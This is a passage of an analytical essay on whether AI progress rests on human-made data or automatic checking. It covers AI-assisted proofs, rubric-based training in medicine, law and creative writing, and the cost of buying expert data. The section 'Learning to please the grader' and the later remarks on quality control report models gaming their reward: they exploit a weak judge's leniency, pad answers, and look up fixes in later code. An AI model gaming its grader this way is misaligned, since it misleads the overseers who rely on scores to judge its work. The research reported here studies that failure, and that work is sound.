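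The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), concludes that current AI could not have solved the problem alone. Claude's failure at the same problem in August, when a non-mathematician was in charge, seems to support him. But Anthropic may have used a stronger model in November, and the literature had also changed. Alpöge's timeline of the advances runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result, to 16 November. To test Marcus's claim, Anthropic could give the November model everything that was public on 6 October and see whether it finds a proof without Alpöge.

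Guidance of this kind amounts to very little data. Choosing one promising direction out of a thousand conveys about ten bits, but it can save 999 failed searches. A company with enough computing power can try many directions at once, as OpenAI did with the versions of Navier–Stokes, if it can reliably recognise the one that worked. Checking then replaces some of the expert's judgement but takes more computation. OpenAI's agents used about 4,000 times as many tokens on Navier–Stokes as Claude used on the August bound.

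The checking depended on human work. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four requirements: the formal statement must match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, the code must compile, it must prove that statement, and the proof must be valid. Programs did nearly all of the checking for the last three. For the first, the communities relied on a statement already in Mathlib that experts had vetted. If no one had formalised the statement correctly, Lean could have certified 17 million lines that proved something else.

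The literature was the largest human contribution. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Alpöge describes it as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's argument for a simpler version of the problem, in which other mathematical objects replace the whole numbers. Machines produced some of the recent literature, though, including the result of 6 October. As more mathematics produced by models is published, "human-made data" becomes a less accurate name for the literature that models use.

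### Proofs ahead of theories

Progress has been uneven even within mathematics. Patel concedes that it has favoured the parts easiest to check, such as finding counterexamples, over new theories. Toby Ord's objection to Patel rests on the same distinction. Counterexamples are especially good targets because a single one disproves a conjecture, and a program can often confirm it by calculation. This pattern was already visible early in 2026 in smaller differences between fields.

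Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI in an interview before the year's famous proofs that models were better than he was at proving contest-style inequalities. In algebraic geometry and number theory, he said, they mostly searched the literature for something similar and added one or two steps. He suggested that more data probably existed for inequalities, or was easier to generate, and that a model can test an inequality by writing code, which isn't possible for many conjectures in geometry.

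Litt's two explanations are the data view and the checking view, and later events help decide between them. The most celebrated proof in November was in number theory, a field where he had found models weak. Fifty years of work in number theory was already available, and people cannot have added much to it in a few months. So models had become better at using that work, perhaps with help from examples that the companies had bought and not disclosed. Litt had also predicted that AI would solve no Millennium problem on its own within ten years, which now looks too cautious.

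Litt's other observation has held up better. He had not seen models make an interesting new definition, pose a question that showed taste, or build a theory. The literature has plenty of examples, since every research paper contains definitions and many end with open questions. A model trained on that literature can easily produce more of them. But the literature mostly omits the definitions that mathematicians tried and abandoned, and their reasons for abandoning them. In the terms used earlier, the quantity of data is large but its coverage is poor.

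The lack of an automatic check on whether a result is worthwhile looks like the more serious obstacle. Lean accepts any correctly proved theorem, whether it is deep or pointless. In the interview with Patel, Tao says that whether an idea proves fruitful depends on later developments and on what other people adopt, so it may never be possible to train AI on fruitfulness the way it is trained on narrower problems. His example is Copernicus, whose theory that the planets circle the Sun predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older theory. A grader that rewarded accuracy would have rejected Copernicus's theory, which surpassed Ptolemy's only after Johannes Kepler worked out the true shape of the orbits.

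Partial progress poses a milder form of the same difficulty. Tao compared the models available in March to machines that jump higher than any person but cannot hold on halfway up a cliff and pull others up. A finished proof is right or wrong, but there is no agreed score for a useful intermediate step. The Navier–Stokes agents were already doing some of what he found lacking, since they passed on their findings and built on an easier result. They also had a fixed goal by which someone could judge whether a finding was useful.

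One argument for the data view remains. Litt points out that mathematicians learn a new object by playing with it for months, while a model has only a paper or two to read about a new theory. His example was Peter Scholze's theory of Gestalten, a new kind of space. Davidson calls this shortage the paradigm tax. But the tests with obscure programming languages suggest a remedy wherever checking is available. GPT-5.4 learned to work in languages with almost no published programs when it had a manual and could run its code. Definitions written in Lean would similarly let a model try small theorems in a new theory and see which ones hold. This would teach it the theory's consequences, but not whether the theory was worth having.

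Tao suggested that the sociology of science might supply a measure of that, from traces such as citations or how often people mention an idea at conferences. A developer could train a model only on mathematics published before 1990, ask it for definitions and conjectures, and score the ones that mathematicians later took up. This would test the model's taste against an existing human record, so it would need both automatic checking and human-made data. It would also give no credit for good questions that nobody has asked yet.

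## Whether work that needs judgement can be scored automatically

No program can check a contract, a diagnosis or a short story the way Lean checks a proof, but developers still train models on all three, using a stand-in for an expert's opinion to score the work. If the stand-in is reliable, the checking view predicts that models will start to improve at law, medicine and prose as they did at mathematics.

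### From preferences to rubrics

The oldest stand-in is a preference model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to give every answer a score *r*. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If two options have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as likely as possible.

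A general-purpose model can also compare two answers directly, without training on human choices. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on pairs of short stories from Reddit. The best general-purpose judge agreed with people's choices 73% of the time, and preference models trained on 43,827 pairs agreed 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Direct comparison is also slow, because comparing every pair among just eight attempts takes 28 comparisons.

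Neither method gives a reason for its verdict. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, warn that preference models tend to latch on to length, formatting and the quirks of the people who made the choices. Their alternative at Scale AI was to write the reasons down first:

1. An expert, or a strong model with a reference answer to work from, lists the criteria that a good answer to one particular question should meet, usually 7 to 20 of them, and gives each a weight.
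2. The model in training writes several answers.
3. A second model, the judge, reads each answer and decides whether it meets each criterion.
4. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets.

If *w* is a criterion's weight, and *c* is 1 when the answer meets the criterion and 0 when it does not, the reward for an answer is

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose a manufacturer asks for a supply contract. The table uses Gunjal and colleagues' weights for "essential" and "important" criteria and for "pitfalls" to avoid.

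| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits the manufacturer's liability to the price of the goods (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Names the courts that will hear disputes (important) | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Avoids promising a fixed delivery date (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 1.9 ÷ 2.6 = 0.73 | 1.6 ÷ 2.6 = 0.62 |

Training then works as it does with a verifier. Both drafts are flawed and would have scored zero if marked only right or wrong, but the model can still learn from the difference between their rubric scores. The result depends on the weights, and draft B would have won if the expert had given the clause about courts a weight of 1.1. The expert therefore has to make exact judgements in advance, when writing the rubric.

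Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark out of ten. This worked somewhat better than adding up weighted marks for each criterion, probably because fixed weights suit some answers badly, but the reason for a mark is harder to see.

### Experiments in medicine, science and law

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 3,500 medical questions and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a test for which doctors wrote the criteria. The model scored 23.9% after training on a judge's plain mark out of ten, 34.8% after training on the doctors' rubrics, and 35.9% after training on rubrics that a model had written from reference answers. Training on rubrics written without reference answers gave 32.0%, and training the model to imitate expert answers gave the lowest score, 20.4%. In the group's main comparison, the same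 judge gave the training rewards and graded the final test, so a model that had only learned what that judge scores highly would have scored well.

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much doctors' corrections add to rubrics drafted by a model. For each of 7,034 real medical questions, three doctors chose between two answers, and GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric based on the majority's choice. One doctor then corrected the draft and another checked the corrections. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 5.2% on the hard part of HealthBench before training, 21.2% after training on the uncorrected drafts, and 22.9% after training on the corrected ones. A model again graded the answers, using doctors' criteria. The corrections added little on this test, though the drafts already drew on the doctors' choices.

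The doctors also disagreed with one another. All three made the same choice on only 55.2% of the questions, compared with the 25% expected if each had tossed a coin. A judge that always agreed with the majority would still often disagree with an individual doctor.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people can notice the improvement from this kind of training. A model extracted a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan from each of 6,872 machine-learning papers. Qwen3-30B then practised writing plans, and a frozen copy of it graded them against the criteria. For 100 new goals, 25 machine-learning researchers compared the trained model's plans with the original model's and preferred the trained model's 70% of the time.

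The improvement was consistent but modest, with the average mark rising from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The researchers judged the new plans sounder, but usually found the old ones more feasible and clearer to carry out. The study compared two versions of a model, so it does not show how the plans from either version compare with those a good researcher would write.

In law, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) had a model turn 24,406 Korean court judgments into rubrics for *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*. Each rubric lists the issues the parties disputed and how the court decided them. Two groups of lawyers scored the same 44 answers with the rubrics and agreed very closely, at 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The better model judges agreed with the lawyers less closely, at 0.62 to 0.74. These models were too lenient,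 because they accepted legal concepts that were merely similar to the right one.

Training on these rubrics made a model's conclusions more accurate, but the model covered fewer of the issues, and a missed issue can lose a case. The group also left out cases in which the judge has discretion, for example to choose a sentence between six months and two years. Its results therefore apply only to legal questions that the rules settle, and the harder kind of legal judgement remains untested.

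### How much human work the rubrics need

| Experiment | Rubrics available for training | What people supplied | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues, medicine | About 20,000 in the main experiment, all written by a model | Some of the reference answers | A model |
| Lyu and colleagues, medicine | 7,034 drafted by a model and corrected by doctors, then 16,872 written by a model | 632 hours of work by 111 doctors | A model, using doctors' criteria |
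| Goel and colleagues, research plans | 6,872 written by a model | The published papers | 25 researchers |
| Lee and colleagues, law | 24,106 written by a model | The published judgments | A model |

People wrote almost none of these rubrics from scratch. Lyu and colleagues used experts most efficiently in the second stage of their work, when they and the doctors condensed the corrected rubrics into 119 general principles, such as stating the limits of advice given without an examination. GPT-5.1 then used the principles to write rubrics for 16,872 further questions, and the small model's score rose to 27.2%. The 632 hours cost about $15,000, or roughly five minutes and two dollars for each original question.

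Rubrics therefore need much less new expert work than demonstrations do, and each one can score any number of attempts. But they still depend on existing human data. The models that wrote the rubrics drew on research papers, court judgments and doctors' choices, which already contained the experts' reasons. A court judgment explains why one side won, but nobody publishes a similar explanation of a private negotiation. The approach works best where people have recorded their reasoning, as the data view would predict.

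Machine-written rubrics also seem to work less well when a task needs very specific expertise. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports that they did not consistently help models judge legal answers, probably because they were generic, while lawyers' rubrics addressed the particular case. Careful rubrics are expensive. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal test, paid each expert $44 to $74 per case for a reference answer and rubric, and three experts worked on every case. At that rate, 7,034 cases would cost $0.9 million to $1.6 million.

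Practice against a rubric can also succeed where imitation fails. When Goel and colleagues trained a small model to copy reference plans, its score fell from 12.0% to 3.4%, while practice with a rubric raised the same model to 21.7%. The model trained to copy picked up the style of the plans, including their opening words, but began to ignore requirements stated in the goal. This supports the checking view, because the human-made material was more useful as a source of criteria than as a set of examples.

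### Learning to please the grader

A model trained on scores for judged work may learn to please the grader instead of doing better work. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) measured this for rubrics in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model on medical questions with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and had three much stronger models check the judge's verdicts. Early in training, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria for which the small model had newly gained credit. By the end, they rejected 65%. The reward rose throughout, but the model's score on HealthBench peaked partway through and then lost a quarter of the gain.

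The weak judge's mistakes had patterns that a model can exploit. When a criterion asked for two things, the judge often accepted an answer with only one. It also gave credit for points that an answer only implied, or for mentioning the right topic without making the required claim. With a stronger judge, the share of wrongly credited criteria was lower, at 15% to 21%, and did not grow.

The rubrics were also incomplete, which remained a problem even with the stronger judge. The three strong models preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of the questions when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the original model's for 78.4% when they judged the same answers without the rubric. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

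About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for including something, such as a fact or a warning to see a doctor. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble, so a model can gain points by adding more material. The legal experiment found the opposite pattern, with better accuracy and poorer coverage. Its scoring scheme gave eight points out of ten for correct conclusions and only two for coverage, so there too the models improved most at what earned the most points.

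All the graders in the medical experiment were models, so doctors might have judged the answers differently. But Goel and colleagues note that model judges tend to favour longer answers, which makes the graders' preference for the shorter originals more convincing.

Developers have several ways to limit the damage:

- **Limit the length.** Goel and colleagues penalised plans of more than 750 words.
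- **Hide part of the rubric.** *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests a method that leaves out some criteria at random at each step, so that the model never practises against quite the same rubric twice.
- **Revise the rubric during training.** Scale AI says that rubrics updated by comparing the model's own answers beat fixed rubrics written by people.
- **Stop early.** Goel and colleagues chose a version from step 100, because a stronger judge's scores stopped rising with the training judge's after about step 120.

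Stopping early is hardest for the leading companies, which have no stronger model to act as the second judge. They would need human judges, and the final comparison of research plans alone took experts 225 hours for 100 goals. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write an answer with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answer without the rubric. The model's behaviour with and without the rubric grew more alike while the model was really improving, and stopped doing so at about the time the strong judges' scores peaked. If this holds for large models, companies could tell when to stop training, though they would still have to fix an incomplete rubric some other way.

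### Creative writing

Publishers and websites have produced more good prose than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, but creative writing is very hard to check reliably because readers disagree about which of it is good.

Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos as 3Blue1Brown, said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* that he thinks models can tell a mediocre student essay from a good one, but not a good essay from one that people would choose to read. He thinks they may even prefer the less insightful piece. If so, training a model against a model judge would stop improving its writing at about the level of a good student. Good writing also needs surprises at exactly the right points, and making a model choose its words more randomly puts them in the wrong places.

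Patel, who was interviewing Sanderson, added that a writer has to imagine what is happening in the reader's mind at each sentence, which models do badly. Sanderson was not surprised, because people partly understand others' feelings by reproducing them in their own bodies, and a model has no body like theirs. Patel also said that ugly code can still produce a working product, whereas every weak sentence makes a piece of writing worse for its reader.

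*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared seven versions of two small open models, taken from successive stages of training. Each version wrote 200 very short stories. Later training made the stories more predictable but barely changed the models' preference for predictable stories when they acted as judges. A judge's preference for predictable stories therefore does not fully explain bland writing, and changing that preference might not be enough to fix it.

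Blind comparisons with professional writers are more encouraging. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers with graduate training in creative writing compete with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked only from instructions and examples in the prompt, expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7% of comparisons. After the models were trained further on an author's complete works, expert judges preferred the AI writing in 62% of comparisons. Ordinary readers preferred the AI writing in both cases.

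This gain came from human-made data, without any automatic score, as the data view predicts. But the task was to imitate a known author, whose books showed the models what to aim for. Sanderson had a different task in mind: writing something new that people want to read. The studies also tested models at a single point in time, so they cannot show how quickly AI writing is improving.

Ordinary readers' preferences make a poor training signal. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) collected 10,920 judgements from 28 trained writers and 516 other college-educated readers. Agreement on writing quality was 0.41 among the trained writers and 0.08 among the other readers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A preference model trained on the other readers' judgements would learn from near-random choices, plus a general liking for AI prose. Trained writers would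 give a clearer signal, but there are far fewer of them.

A score from a model judge can be misleading too. Lyu and colleagues trained their small model only on medical questions, yet its creative writing score on an automatically graded test rose from 13.2% to 55.3%. The model may have become better at following instructions in general, which would also help it write stories. But it seems unlikely that medical training improved its fiction so much, so the test probably measures something other than literary quality.

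Another approach is to record how writers work. *COIG-Writer* (2025) trained models on Chinese creative writing and the thinking behind each piece. Human judges' preference for the models' Chinese writing rose by 25.5 percentage points, but only when the training also included about twelve times as much general material. The gain hardly carried over to English. Recording the process helped where finished texts alone had not been enough, but the records may have to be collected separately for each language.

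### A census of improvement loops

*System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys the whole range of fields for improvement loops, meaning AI systems that study their own failures, change their own training data, tools or parameters, and start the next round from the changed version. It counts 55 loops in 22 fields as of August 2026. It ranks the fields on a five-step ladder by how a test of each field's practical work checks an answer.

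| How a result is checked | Fields | Loops | Fields without a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Running tests or matching an exact answer | 9, including software and olympiad mathematics | 41 | None |
| 2. Simulation | 2 | 10 | Engineering design |
| 3. Reproducing a reported result | 2 | 2 | None |
| 4. An experiment with physical equipment | 3 | 1, in robotics | Laboratory biology, materials science |
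| 5. An expert's judgement against a rubric | 6 | 1, in law | Medicine, economics, history, philosophy, classical languages |

The only loop in law sorted cases by criminal charge, which a program can check against the record. In fields that depend on judgement, no loop worked on the tasks that require it.

Fields that are harder to check had fewer loops, with a correlation of −0.75 between a field's step on the ladder and its number of loops. Fields where models were more able also had more loops. When Tan and colleagues held ability constant, the link with checking remained strong (−0.67). When they held checking constant, the link with ability fell to 0.45 and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that checking, not ability, determines where self-improvement can happen.

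The second half of that conclusion has weaker support than the first. Only 17 fields had an ability score, and with so few, a correlation of 0.45 could reflect a real effect. The scores are also hard to compare, because those for medicine, economics, history and philosophy come from GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions, while the score for software comes from Claude Opus 5 on real repairs. Using them together can therefore adjust for ability only roughly.

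The ranking is fairer because Tan and colleagues judged each field by its practical work, without looking at how many loops it had. But giving each field a single step hides a lot of variety within it. Law includes both sorting cases by charge and advising a client whether to settle, and a program can check only the first.

The lack of entries for some fields in the census is weak evidence that self-improvement is impossible there. The census excludes techniques that only train a model, so it leaves out the rubric experiments in medicine, although they show a model improving against an automatic score. It also requires a numerical result on a named test, which favours fields where such tests are easy to produce. Finally, it doesn't record failed attempts, so a field that ten groups had tried and abandoned would look the same as one that nobody had tried.

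The latest update strengthens the pattern. The number of loops rose from 22 to 55, and all 33 additions were on the first two steps of the ladder. Researchers are still choosing the fields that are easiest to check. *LegalEvolver* (2026), which appeared in November, after the census, is a step towards harder work. It trains a legal research agent on rubrics for how well it searches for and uses sources, as well as on whether it predicts the right law, charge and prison term. The rubrics score part of the reasoning, but the answer is still checked against the court's decision.

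## Whether expert knowledge can be bought or recorded fast enough

Courts and scientists publish their reasoning, so models could turn judgments and research papers into rubrics with little new human work. Investment bankers, auditors and sales managers rarely do, so an AI company that wants to teach a model these jobs has to pay people to write down what they know, or record them while they work. The number of good people available and the time each attempt takes may be bigger obstacles than money.

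### What AI companies buy

The best-known purchase of expert knowledge is OpenAI's Project Mercury. El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload*, reports that more than 100 former investment bankers, including some from Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley, earned $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models (spreadsheets that forecast a company's results). According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, outside firms recruited the participants, some of whom were MBA students at Harvard and MIT, and each person built one spreadsheet a week. OpenAI could use a prompt and its finished spreadsheet as a demonstration for its AI to imitate, or as an answer key for marking the AI's attempts.

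If 100 people each make one spreadsheet a week, they produce about 5,000 a year. Even if each spreadsheet took a full 40-hour week, the annual wages would be only about $31 million. How much the project improved OpenAI's models is unknown.

Much of this work goes through middlemen such as Mercor, which began in 2023 as a recruitment business. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from AI model developers. These figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained and the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026) summarised. In November, Mercor's chief executive announced new funding at a valuation of $20 billion and said the company's network had more than five million experts (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

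Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, or some $410 million for the half-year. Pay varies widely, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. If the average were $100 an hour, the $410 million would have bought about 4.1 million hours, the work of roughly 4,000 full-time people over the half-year. That is less than an hour for each member of the network, so most members would have had little or no paid work.

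### Practice built from existing software

Contractors also help to build RL environments. The cheapest kind comes from the saved history of software projects. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe how a public collection called SWE-rebench makes its tasks (this is Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis again):

1. A program searches GitHub for accepted changes that solved a clearly described problem and came with tests.
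2. A language model reads the project's files and works out how to install it.
3. The program runs the tests with and without the change. It keeps the task only if at least one test fails without the change, all the failing tests pass with it, and nothing else breaks.

The model in training then starts from the project as it was before the change and has to make the tests pass. About 450,000 changes produced 21,336 tasks, or under 5%. A related method deliberately adds faults to a working program and keeps those that make a test fail. Private code is valuable for this purpose because models have not trained on it, and Kourabi and Patel believe buyers are acquiring failed startups for their code.

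Office software has no comparable public history of work, so some of the more than 35 startups that sell environments build copies of websites and business applications for AI agents to practise in. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. One industry insider told Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people at AI developers and environment companies for Epoch AI, that a faithful copy of a complicated product such as the messaging service Slack can cost around $300,000. Deeptune, which Mercor bought in July, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications.

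Even with a copy of the Bloomberg terminal, a finance specialist still has to write each task, such as finding five years of growth rates, and supply the correct figures for the grader. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. One of them, a researcher at an AI developer, complained that many copied websites have too many faults to be useful. An agent that practises in a copied sales database can also learn to record a sale without learning why the customer agreed to it.

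### Spending on data and on computing

AI companies spend far more on computing than on data. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the stock-market filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments in the year from September 2025. That would be about 5% of its computing bill for the first nine months of 2026, which also covered serving customers. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, from the venture capital firm Wing, estimates that Anthropic spent only tens of millions of dollars a year on environments for coding and computer use.

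Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. At the generous estimate above, a year of Project Mercury would cost as much as about 14 hours of that computing.

Totals for the industry are much less certain. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, cites rough estimates from investors and insiders that AI companies spent more than $10 billion on data in 2025. The revenue of the best-known sellers accounts for less than half of that. Mercor took in less than $614 million that year, Kourabi and Patel put Surge's sales at close to $1 billion a year, and Scale AI had forecast $2 billion. Either smaller sellers and the AI companies' own data teams make up the rest, or the estimate is too high.

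ddkang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, reaches the opposite conclusion from the company accounts because the comparison counts only the marginal computing that trains a model. Transformer reports that most research computing goes on experiments and on producing data instead of on final training runs. Some guesses put data production at around 20% of all computing, which would be nearly $4 billion at OpenAI's projected level. If that is right, a company's largest payment for data may be to its own data centres.

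For a single RL task, the cost of the task and the cost of the computing are closer. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that a model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens:

$$64 \times 500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$480$$

If the company uses the task in five training runs, the computing costs $2,400. Saving a few hundred dollars by buying a bad task would then waste much more on computing, so they predicted that companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. All three worked at Mechanize, which sells environments, and they valued tokens at the price customers pay, which is probably higher than the cost of producing them. But the argument also holds at lower token prices, and it explains why companies want better tasks as well as more of them.

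At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion buys 500,000 to 5 million tasks. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* divides American work into 923 occupations, so the money would pay for roughly 540 to 5,400 tasks in each. Toner guessed in 2025 that AI could learn a new field from hundreds or thousands of examples once it had general skills from checkable work. If she was right, one large company could already afford to cover the whole US economy.

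Companies' purchases suggest that skills carry over less easily than that. An environment founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. Demand is moving towards tasks involving expense reports, spreadsheets and customer databases, which companies would hardly need to buy if practice on mathematics and code were enough.

### Recording people at work

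Writing tasks one at a time is slow, and recording people at work could produce far more material. In the Forethought paper, Davidson imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months. That would give about 333 years of experience per job, or about 667,000 working hours.

Doing this for all 923 occupations would take 923,000 people and about 615 million hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost about $62 billion, a seventh of the nearly $440 billion that OpenAI expects to spend on training by 2030, according to internal projections reported by The Decoder. The extra cost could be much lower, since employers already pay these people to do their jobs. It could also be higher, because an occupation such as "lawyer" covers many kinds of work, including tax advice and criminal defence.

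Whether 300 years is enough depends on sample efficiency. Suppose a person needs *Y* years of practice to become good at a job, a model needs *k* times as much, and *N* people make recordings. The recording then takes

$$T=\frac{kY}{N}$$

years. The table assumes that a person needs three years.

| Data the model needs, compared with a person | Experience needed | Time with 1,000 people recording | People needed to finish in four months |
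|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 3 years | About a day | 9 |
| 10 times as much | 30 years | 11 days | 90 |
| 100 times | 300 years | 3.6 months | 900 |
| 1,000 times | 3,000 years | 3 years | 9,000 |
| 10,000 times | 30,000 years | 30 years | 90,000 |

Davidson's plan therefore works even if the model needs 100 times as much data as a person, but not if it needs at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much, as Dwarkesh Patel estimated for self-driving cars. Davidson's calculation assumes a model that learns much better, which he expects an intelligence explosion to produce, so it shows that recording would be quick after the explosion but gives little evidence about the years before.

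A thousand people working for four months also see different things from one person working for 300 years. Their recordings would not show any lawsuit or large merger that lasted longer than four months from beginning to end. An event that occurs once in ten working years would appear about 33 times, but one that occurs once in a thousand working years would have only a 28% chance of appearing. Davidson accepts that some skills belong to a single role, so AI would have to shadow the one person who has them. *N* is then 1, and a model that learns as well as a person would take as long as an apprentice.

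Tom Reed's objection, in his example of the chipmaker TSMC, is that the first recordings will not work. If each round takes *T* months of recording and *c* months to discover what was missing and change the procedure, then *r* rounds take

$$r\,(T+c)$$

months. With four months of recording and two of correction, one round takes six months, three take a year and a half, and five take two and a half years. Transformer's account of Reed's argument has such delays stretching the explosion by several years, which fits five rounds or more.

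A model that learned as efficiently as a person would need only about a day of recording per round, so three rounds would take about six months, nearly all spent on corrections. Better learning methods thus shorten the recording much more than the corrections. They might also reduce the number of rounds, because Davidson expects an efficient learner to cope with data as messy as what people learn from. But no learner can recover what the recording left out, such as a warning that an engineer heard from a colleague before switching the camera on.

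Reed and Davidson are also partly describing different periods. Reed's objection concerns AI research and chipmaking, which AI would have to master before or during an explosion. AI's learning would still be inefficient then, and Davidson also thinks a lack of data could cause delays at that stage. Neither has evidence for the number of rounds, but a trial in one department of one company would provide some.

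### Top experts and quality control

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds RL environments for several leading AI companies. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the AI will read. Writing good tasks takes skilled red teamers, people who test systems by attacking them, and McIntyre told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire."

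Raw recordings are not an easy substitute, and McIntyre considers them too unstructured for current methods. A video of an accountant's screen shows what she clicked, but it may not show why, or whether the accounts turned out to be right. A model also can't practise in a video, so someone has to recreate the starting point, state the goal and write a grader. If specialists turned one hour in every hundred of Davidson's recordings into a $1,000 task, the cost would be about $6.7 million per job and $6 billion for all 923. The companies could afford that, but they would have to supervise the making of six million tasks, and McIntyre warns that if anyone tries to go too quickly, "you'll just produce slop."

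One founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed disagrees that experts are scarce, saying that finding them is not that hard but managing them and checking their work is. Both accounts are plausible, because few people have long experience in the new specialism of attacking AI systems, while Mercor seems to have far more registered professionals than paid work for them.

The checking is laborious. Supervisors have to make sure that contractors do not have a language model write the material. Every grader needs many rounds of testing against reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a program may look up the fix in a later version of the project. Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

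A set of tasks that improved last year's model may therefore do almost nothing for this year's. Its replacement has to be harder, so fewer people can write it. Higher pay will attract more of the existing experts, but it cannot quickly produce more people with twenty years of experience.

Davidson replies that "the market economy will find a way", and spending on outside data did grow to billions of dollars a year within about two years. AI can also do part of the work by drafting tasks and searching graders for loopholes. Kourabi and Patel see considerable promise in model-written rubrics, though at the start of 2026 the companies were still mainly buying human-written ones.

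Sceptics answer that AI must understand a messy workplace before it can simulate one, and that it needs data from the workplace to understand it. This is a strong objection to practising only in simulation, but a weaker one where a few real recordings and a copy of the real software can show where the simulation is wrong.

### Companies that keep their data

Much of the most useful data belongs to employers, who may not want to share it. A bank's old deal files show how it wins business, and an AI trained on them might help its competitors. Davidson observes that AI companies now win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

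AI companies guard their own information in the same way. After Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, several of Meta's rivals largely stopped buying from Scale so that Meta could not see which data they wanted most. Software owners restrict access too. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent, and Google has made it harder for outsiders to copy data from products such as Gmail. Even a company willing to share its data risks leaks. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta's business because of a security breach.

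Davidson replies that an AI company could offer a company more for its data than that company ever expects to earn from it, perhaps paying in shares, because an AI trained on the data would create value across the economy. Or it could train an AI that works only for the company that supplied the data, which would then keep its advantage. He admits that managers may prefer to run their own business or hold out for more money, that employees may resist being replaced, and that people may not trust the AI company to keep its word. He expects competition to overcome most of this, since a firm that refuses AI will struggle once a rival has adopted it. A government office or a hospital without competitors faces much less pressure, and his forecast that AI would learn most work within a year of the explosion covers only competitive industries.

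The exclusive arrangement already exists on a small scale. Foody describes companies that take an open model, train it on their own work and keep the result. But AI developers provide about 91% of Mercor's revenue. Mercor expects their share to fall below a third by 2030, a forecast it made while raising money.

Exclusivity also prevents companies from pooling their recordings. Suppose an insurer has 20 people who handle complex claims, and a person needs three years to learn the job. If a model learns as efficiently as a person, the insurer could record enough data in about eight weeks. If the model needs 100 times as much data, recording it would take 15 years. The model could learn the general part of the job from data that AI companies buy elsewhere, and would then need the insurer's recordings only to learn its own rules and habits. Even so, Davidson's second reply depends much more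 than his first on the model learning efficiently.

### Self-driving cars

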